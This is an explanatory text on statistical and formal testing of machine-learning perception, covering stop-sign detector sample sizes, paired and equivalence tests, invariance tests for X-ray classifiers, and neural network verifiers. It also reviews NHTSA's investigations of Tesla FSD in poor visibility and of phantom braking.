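The requirement must also hold in all 1,728 combinations of the weather, light and damage conditions that Hawkins lists. With 59 frames for each, the engineers need 101,952 frames, about twice as many as the images they have for all 43 types of sign. But if the true miss rate were just over 5% in every combination, about 84 combinations would still pass by luck. Keeping the chance of even one lucky pass below 5% takes 204 frames without a miss per combination, or 352,512 in total. The 59-frame test also rejects good detectors too often, since one that misses 1% of frames in every combination would fail in about 770 of them.

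The engineers could instead make one claim about all driving, which needs far fewer frames but is much weaker. Burton's acceptance criterion for such a claim weights each input by how often it occurs on the road, while a measured failure rate usually weights all test inputs equally. Say the detector misses 1% of frames in clear weather and 20% in fog, and fog makes up 2% of driving. The rate on the road is then about 1.4%, but a test set that is half fog gives 10.5%. If the detector missed every sign in fog, its road-weighted rate would still be only about 3%, which meets the 5% requirement, so fog needs its own limit.

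### Why 300 video frames can count as 19

The formula assumes independent tests, but a wall or a bank of fog can make a detector miss the same sign in frame after frame. A standard correction for n frames, with m frames per sign and a correlation ρ between frames of the same sign, is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 30 frames of each of 10 signs and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 frames count as 300/15.5, or about 19, independent tests. The upper limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 14%. Filming each sign for longer barely helps, because a sign can count for at most 1/ρ tests, which is two here. With 180 frames per sign, the 1,800 frames count as about 20 tests. Filming 31 signs with 30 frames each is enough to reach 59 tests.

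A test with no misses also gives no information about the correlation, which can only show up in how misses cluster. The cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count signs instead of frames. Ten signs with no misses then give an upper limit of 26% on the miss rate.

Edited images have the same problem. Engineers could edit each of 59 photographs into all 1,728 combinations to get the full 101,952 images. They would learn a lot about how the model handles those 59 signs in different weather, but they would not have tested it on unusual posts or backgrounds missing from the photographs.

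### Comparing each image with its own edited copy

When the engineers compare clear and hazy images, they should analyse each pair and not just the two totals. If the detector finds 900 of 1,000 signs in clear images and 890 in haze, the haze might have made it miss 10 signs it found in clear images, or miss 50 of those and find 40 that it missed in clear images.

| | 10 lost, none gained | 50 lost, 40 gained |
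|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 1 point | 1 point |
| Flip rate | 1% | 9% |
| Chance of so uneven a split if losses and gains are equally likely | 0.2% | about 30% |
| Conventional verdict | significant change | no significant change |
| 95% upper limit on the net loss | 1.5 points | 2.6 points |
| 95% upper limit on the flip rate | about 2% | about 11% |

The third row is a sign test, which uses only the signs that flipped. Getting ten losses and no gains by chance is as unlikely as a coin landing on the same side ten times in a row. Ignoring the pairing would give both columns the same result, a loss of 1 point with a margin of error of 2.7 points, and would hide the clear effect in the first.

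The conventional verdict is misleading here, because only the detector in the second column gets "no significant change", although it changes its answer on nine times as many signs as the detector in the first.

### Showing that a change is small

A result of "no significant change" means only that the data are compatible with no change, and they may also be compatible with a large one. If haze makes the detector lose 3 of 20 signs and gain none, the sign test gives p = 0.25, which is far from significant, yet the true loss could be as high as 34%. A smaller test is more likely to give this result, so an engineer who wants a pass has a reason to use fewer test cases.

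An equivalence test requires evidence that the change is small. The engineers choose the largest acceptable change before the test, and the detector passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within it. For stop signs, usually only the loss matters, so they need to check only the interval's upper limit. If the acceptable loss is 2 points, the detector in the first column above passes because its upper limit is 1.5 points, and the other fails because its upper limit is 2.6. The conventional test gives the opposite result for both detectors. To support an invariance claim, the engineers should also set a limit on the flip rate, because gains can't offset losses in that measure.

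The requirement can determine the acceptable loss. If the detector misses 2% of frames in clear weather and is allowed to miss 5%, haze can add up to 3 percentage points. For fog, Hawkins instead requires the detector to be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs. Supporting that claim takes results from human drivers on the same foggy scenes and a limit on how much worse the detector can do and still count as "no worse". The example plots the detector's precision at each haze level but includes no human results.

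### A hypothesis test for X-ray classifiers

The statistical test that Ma and colleagues built for chest X-ray classifiers works without pairs of real X-rays that differ only in the patient attribute, which in their main experiments was self-reported race:

1. Train an encoder that compresses an X-ray into a short description z, and a second network that removes as much information about the attribute from z as it can.
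2. Train a diffusion model to generate an X-ray from a description and a chosen value a of the attribute.
3. Generate several X-rays for the same z and a, and average the classifier's answers to get g(a, z). Average over the attribute as well to get h(z).
4. On separate test X-rays, multiply the classifier's answer Ŷ by g and by h, and use a t-test to check whether the two averages differ.

The theory behind the last step is that

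average of Ŷ·g − average of Ŷ·h = average of (g − h)²

This difference is 0 only if the attribute never changes the expected answer for a given description. For instance, if a classifier's average answer is 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for another, equally common group, then h, the overall average, is 0.5. The average of 0.6² and 0.4² is 0.26, and h² is 0.25. The difference is 0.01, which is the square of 0.1, the distance between each group's average and h.

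Ma and colleagues report 100 t-tests, one for each combination of ten networks, five diagnoses and two large collections of X-rays. Of these, 63 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about five expected if no network depended on race. For fluid around the lungs, 19 of 20 tests were significant, but only 3 of 20 were for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. No network passed for all five diagnoses.

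The researchers describe the networks without a significant result as invariant, which is a stronger conclusion than the test allows. The test assumes invariance and looks for evidence against it, so a small sample or a noisy generator makes a pass more likely. Most of the published figures are consistent with a sample of about 100 X-rays per test. The method is therefore better at finding a dependence than at supporting a safety claim. To support a safety claim, the engineers would need an upper limit on the average of (g − h)² and a tolerance to compare it with.

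The significant results also depend on the generator. Ma and colleagues had a separate classifier check the generated X-rays, and it recognised the intended race in 88.7% to 93.7% of them. Some edits therefore didn't work, which could hide a dependence on race. The generator could also make a classifier seem to depend on race when it doesn't. In one of the collections, race was correlated with all five diagnoses, so a generator could learn to alter signs of disease when it changes race, much as RadEdit's text-only version removed chest drains along with the collapsed lung. The classifier being tested would then fail even though it responded correctly to the disease.

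About half of the 63 significant differences are negative, although an average of squares can't be negative. If these figures come from step 4, errors in estimating g and h must explain some of them. The appendix also describes a plain comparison of the answers for original and edited X-rays, which could give differences of either sign.

Ma and colleagues validated the test against a measure of the classifier's true invariance. In their artificial data, they knew how the attribute affected everything else, so the agreement on that data is good evidence for the test. But for the real X-rays, the measure itself relied on the generator. They acknowledge that the method assumes the description z captures all the relevant factors, and that they haven't adequately shown this.

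### Failures between the tested levels

The number of passed tests can support a claim about an average, such as how often the detector misses a sign under the conditions the engineers sampled. Passing at some haze levels doesn't establish the worst-case claim that no level up to 0.5 causes a miss, because the detector could still miss a sign at a level in between.

Paterson and colleagues found an image for which a correct result at one haze level did not guarantee correct results at lower levels. A small network that sorts photographs into ten classes recognised a truck at a haze level of 0.05, called it a car at levels from about 0.07 to 0.15, recognised it again at 0.18 and 0.2, and was wrong again at 0.365. DeepCert's halving search gave 0.365 as the limit because the network was right at 0.25 and the search then tested only higher levels. The verification program Marabou found the failure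 at 0.07.

A verifier can cover all haze levels at once because it calculates with ranges instead of single values. Suppose white haze (brightness 1) covers a white letter with a brightness of 0.9 in one colour channel, on a red background with 0.3, and the detector can read the letter if the two differ by at least 0.27. As the haze level goes from 0 to 0.5, the letter's brightness rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and the background's from 0.30 to 0.65. The verifier subtracts the highest background value from the lowest letter value and gets 0.25, which is too low to prove that the detector can read the letter at every level.

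The true minimum is 0.30, because the two extremes occur at different haze levels. If the program splits the range at 0.25, it gets a lower bound of 0.425 for the lower half and 0.275 for the upper half, which proves the claim for every level from 0 to 0.5. Real verifiers do this for every neuron, with tighter bounds, and keep splitting until they find a proof or a counterexample or run out of time. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), works roughly this way.

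### Which image changes a verifier can handle

Haze is easy for a verifier to handle because every pixel changes linearly with one number, the haze level. Brightness is similar. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) adds one input to the network for the change in brightness and limits it to a range. Contrast multiplies the pixels, and most verifiers can't handle the product of two unknowns, so either the image or the contrast has to stay fixed.

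A stop-sign detector also reports a box around the sign. For changes in noise, brightness and contrast, *VerifIoU* (2024) uses an existing verifier to find a range for each coordinate of the box, then calculates a range for the box's overlap with the true box. Bounding each part of the overlap formula separately can make this second range too wide. If the true box is 20 × 20 pixels and each edge of the reported box can be off by up to 2 pixels, the overlap is always at least 0.64. Bounding the parts separately gives a minimum of only 0.36, so a detector that must reach 0.5 would seem to fail even though it passes.

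Blur is much harder. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a detector of wildfires in infrared images taken from aircraft would still report a small fire however the sensor blurred it. Four numbers describe the blurred fire: its position in two directions, the spread of the blur and the fire's intensity. The manufacturer's blur formula was too complex for the verifier, so they trained a small network to imitate it, with an error below the sensor's noise. The detector has only 92,481 parameters and takes images of 25 × 25 pixels.

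| Claim | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fire up to twice as intense never lowers the score | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
| The detector reports the fire under any allowed blur | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

The verifier had four hours on a graphics processor for each claim about blur, and the successful proofs took more than two hours on average. The claim about intensity involves only one number, and the verifier settled every case in minutes. That claim had a high failure rate, 44%, partly because the tolerance was zero. A drop of 0.001 in the score counted as a counterexample, even if the detector would still have reported the fire.

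The competition's benchmarks indicate current limits. They include traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.7 million parameters and images of up to 64 × 64 pixels. The vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters and classify about 60% of unedited images correctly. One benchmark uses a network with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks change only a single pixel. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold for the network in the car.

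No formula describes what happens to each pixel when a brick wall replaces trees. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, avoid pixels altogether. They work with CLIP, which represents images and texts as directions in the same space and gives an image the label whose direction is closest. Two descriptions, such as "a photo of a stop sign" and "a photo of a stop sign in front of a brick wall", define a plane, and the method rotates the image's direction within that plane by an angle φ. The lead of one label over another is then

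A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A, B and C are constants for that image and pair of labels. The program can solve for every angle at which the label changes, which takes far less work than verifying the whole network.

This certificate covers a rotation inside CLIP, and CLIP might represent a photograph of the sign in front of a real wall as a point outside that rotation. Yang and colleagues allow for an error of a chosen size but didn't measure the actual error for real photographs. They did compare the method's predictions with results on sequences of real images whose backgrounds varied. The predicted and observed shares of the range over which the label stayed the same differed by 0 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on the data set. This isn't an independent check, because CLIP had put the images in order. For a safety claim, such a certificate is more a useful prediction of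 which backgrounds to test than a proof.

### Combining proofs with sampling

A proof about haze covers every level in its range, but only for one image, so a claim about stop signs in general still needs a sample of signs. If a verifier proves that the detector finds each of 59 independently chosen signs at every haze level up to 0.5, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the same is true of at least 95% of signs. Without proofs, they would have to test many levels for each sign and still couldn't rule out a gap like the truck's.

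The engineers must also count the signs on which the verifier ran out of time. In the wildfire tests, the blur claim held in 72% of the cases that the verifier settled. But it settled only 760 of 2,011, and the detector may well be weakest on the rest. The true share across all 2,011 could be from 27% to 89%, so the engineers can base a safety claim only on the 27%.

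## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Testers can use simulated haze to find the density at which a detector stops recognising stop signs. On the road, the car also has to detect when the haze is that dense, because the driver may be relying on the system. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether Tesla's cars do this.

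Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, including the original four. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

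The alleged defect also changed. In 2024 it was that FSD failed to respond appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 it was that FSD's degradation detection system failed to detect that poor visibility had impaired the cameras and to warn the driver.

### What NHTSA says failed

FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and introduced the degradation detection system at that time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

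Under ISO 21448, glare, fog and dust are triggering conditions, and here they exposed two functional insufficiencies. FSD's perception failed to detect the vehicle ahead, though a thick enough dust cloud would cause the same failure in any camera system. The monitoring software then did not detect the problem in time. The second weakness is easier to fix in principle, because software can detect fog without detecting the vehicles hidden in it.

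### Tesla's position and its software changes

Tesla has repeatedly said that the system can't drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. This makes the driver responsible for deciding whether conditions are suitable. NHTSA wrote in its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) that drivers may not know they are responsible for choosing the operational design domain.

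Some public statements could add to the confusion. In a letter dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA listed 15 examples of Tesla's public messaging and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, though that doesn't necessarily mean it would have prevented them. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share of about 7% to 70%. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

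NHTSA's summary closing the preliminary evaluation has the same title and mentions a second change. In April 2025 Tesla said that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminated the degradation caused by glare. Even if this is true, it wouldn't necessarily help in fog or dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

Outsiders can't check Tesla's analysis because much of it is confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked NHTSA to keep data on eight reported incidents secret, arguing that competitors could learn how its software works.

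NHTSA's July letter contained 24 requests, with answers due on 12 August. *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the individual crashes and the photon-counting update. By early December, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

### How to test whether a car notices fog

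Dense dust reduces visibility, so an ordinary invariance test would wrongly pass a car that drove into a dust cloud at an unchanged 60 mph. A test for dust has to require the car to slow down or warn the driver.

It also needs a definition of degraded sensing that doesn't depend on the car's own monitor. One option is to call sensing inadequate when FSD detects a stopped vehicle too late for the car to stop before reaching it. A car travelling at 60 mph and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 60 metres to stop. If dense fog cuts the detection distance to 50 metres, FSD can't reliably avoid a stopped vehicle at that speed.

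A test could then have four steps:

1. Drive towards a dummy vehicle in clear air and in increasingly dense fog, and record where FSD detects it.
2. Use those distances to mark the conditions in which sensing is inadequate.
3. Drive through the same conditions with no obstacle, and record when the car warns the driver or slows down.
4. Repeat the third step in clear air and light haze, and count the unnecessary warnings.

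The third step leaves out the obstacle because a warning that comes only when an obstacle appears may be too late. Suppose FSD misses a stopped vehicle that a person could see from 100 metres away in fog. The driver is looking elsewhere and takes three seconds to react to an alert. At 60 mph, the car travels 80 metres in that time and needs another 60 to stop. If the alert comes when the vehicle first becomes visible, the car hits it at about 49 mph. The alert has to come at least 40 metres earlier, so the fog itself has to trigger it. Alternatively, the car could slow to about 47 mph, from which the same driver could stop within 100 metres.

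NHTSA asked Tesla for many of the measurements that such a test would produce. These include how long the system takes to recognize an obscured area after it first appears, and how long after the first detection it issues an alert. NHTSA also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

The fourth step ensures that a monitor can't pass by always warning. Suppose 1% of road stretches are foggy, and the monitor warns on 95% of these and 2% of the clear ones. Over 10,000 stretches, it gives 95 correct warnings and 198 false ones, so about two thirds of its warnings are false. Drivers may learn to ignore the warnings. NHTSA asked for the numbers of correct and false detections for two versions of Tesla's monitor. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

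### What a simulator would have to reproduce

Fog, dust and low sun are hard to schedule, so engineers would probably run much of this test in simulation. The simulated fog has to hide distant objects more than near ones, unlike the uniform haze in DeepCert. The simulated dust has to move and thicken unevenly, and the glare has to overload the simulated camera, not just add a bright sun to the picture. The name "direct photon-counting" suggests that Tesla's software uses the sensor's raw light readings. If so, a simulator that produces only finished images can't test that software.

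The simulator also has to run a continuous drive, because the result depends on when the warning comes. Foggy photographs can show whether the monitor recognises fog, but not whether it does so in time.

A monitor might also respond to simulated fog because the images look artificial, and then miss real fog. Engineers should therefore also test it on simulated clear weather, where it should not raise an alert. A stricter check is to simulate the known crashes with the software the cars were running. If the simulated car warns the driver in good time but the real one didn't, the simulator's results are too optimistic.

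Even a perfect simulation of the car would not include the driver, so engineers would need to test people to find out how quickly someone who has stopped paying attention responds to a yellow symbol without a chime.

### Braking without a sufficient cause

NHTSA's other investigation concerned the opposite error, often called phantom braking. Drivers complained that their Teslas braked when nothing was ahead while adaptive cruise control was engaged. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026) and announced the closure on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

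| | Reduced visibility | Unexpected braking |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | February 2022 |
| Cars | About 3.2 million | 695,000 |
| Alleged fault | No warning, or a late one, when the cameras are impaired | Braking when no obstacle is ahead |
| Incidents counted | 9 | About 25,900 |
| Crashes | 9, one fatal | 0 |
| Status in early December 2026 | Open | Closed without action by Tesla |

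Typically, a car travelling at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver overrode the braking with the accelerator. Many complaints described sunny roads with shadows. A shadow on an empty road is an irrelevant attribute, so testers can use an ordinary invariance test, driving the same stretch with and without the shadow and checking that the car keeps its speed.

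But NHTSA did not establish that shadows caused the braking. Highway drivers often encounter sun and shadows, and the complaints don't show how often cars passed the same shadows without braking. NHTSA did find that the timing of some of Tesla's data matched the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That doesn't establish that the move caused the braking, and complaints also rose around the time of a recall and news coverage.

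In February and March 2022, Tesla released two updates aimed at the braking. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before it closed the case. It cited the low demonstrated hazard and said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

The two faults may involve a trade-off, since reducing a system's sensitivity to prevent unnecessary slowing may cause it to miss more real fog. In the July letter, NHTSA asked about every update since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking related to poor visibility, and whether each had led to more missed detections. NHTSA has not established that any did.

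### What NHTSA has not established

The evidence that the warnings failed is fairly strong, because NHTSA reviewed individual crashes and discussed them with Tesla. The evidence about why they failed is weaker. NHTSA has described its findings as concerns and hasn't determined that the cars have a safety defect.

NHTSA also hasn't shown that removing radar caused the crashes. Tesla gave the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive but isn't evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. A better test would repeat the same approaches in fog with and without radar data. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's tests from before and after the change, and for any comparisons between configurations.

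It is also unclear whether an earlier alert would have prevented each crash, because that depends on whether the driver was watching the road and could see the obstacle. NHTSA says only that the drivers may have been unaware that conditions had exceeded FSD's capability.

The nine crashes also can't show how much fog or glare raises the risk, because NHTSA selected crashes that happened in those conditions. Estimating the risk would require knowing how many miles FSD drove in each condition. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model, but not by visibility.

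### What crash reports add and what they miss

Crash reports come from real cameras, weather and drivers, so they have no reality gap. They can also reveal combinations of conditions that no tester listed. Here they showed that the system's weakness in fog had consequences on the road, which a flip rate cannot measure.

But drivers notice unnecessary braking every time it happens, while they usually notice a missing warning in fog or dust only if there is an obstacle ahead. This may partly explain why NHTSA had thousands of reports about unnecessary braking, the less dangerous fault, and only nine about the other.

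The car's logs may have the same gap, because a search for drives on which the monitor detected poor visibility will leave out the drives on which it failed to detect it. NHTSA's definition of a relevant crash therefore also covers poor visibility that someone identified afterwards or that a driver alleged.

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla has also reported some crashes late, including the fatal crash of 28 November 2023, which it reported seven months afterwards. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) began an audit of numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it.

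Missing reports can make a useless update look effective. Suppose 20 crashes happen in poor visibility in the year before an update and 20 in the year after, over the same number of miles. If Tesla has identified 10 of the earlier crashes but only 5 of the later ones, the update seems to have halved the number of crashes.

Tesla could get better evidence by using weather records to choose which drives to review, instead of relying on crashes or the car's own monitor. Weather stations record when and where there was fog, so engineers could randomly sample FSD drives from those places and times and check in the video whether the car should have warned the driver. This would also reveal cases where the car missed fog on an empty road, and it would give engineers the count of foggy drives they need to calculate a failure rate.
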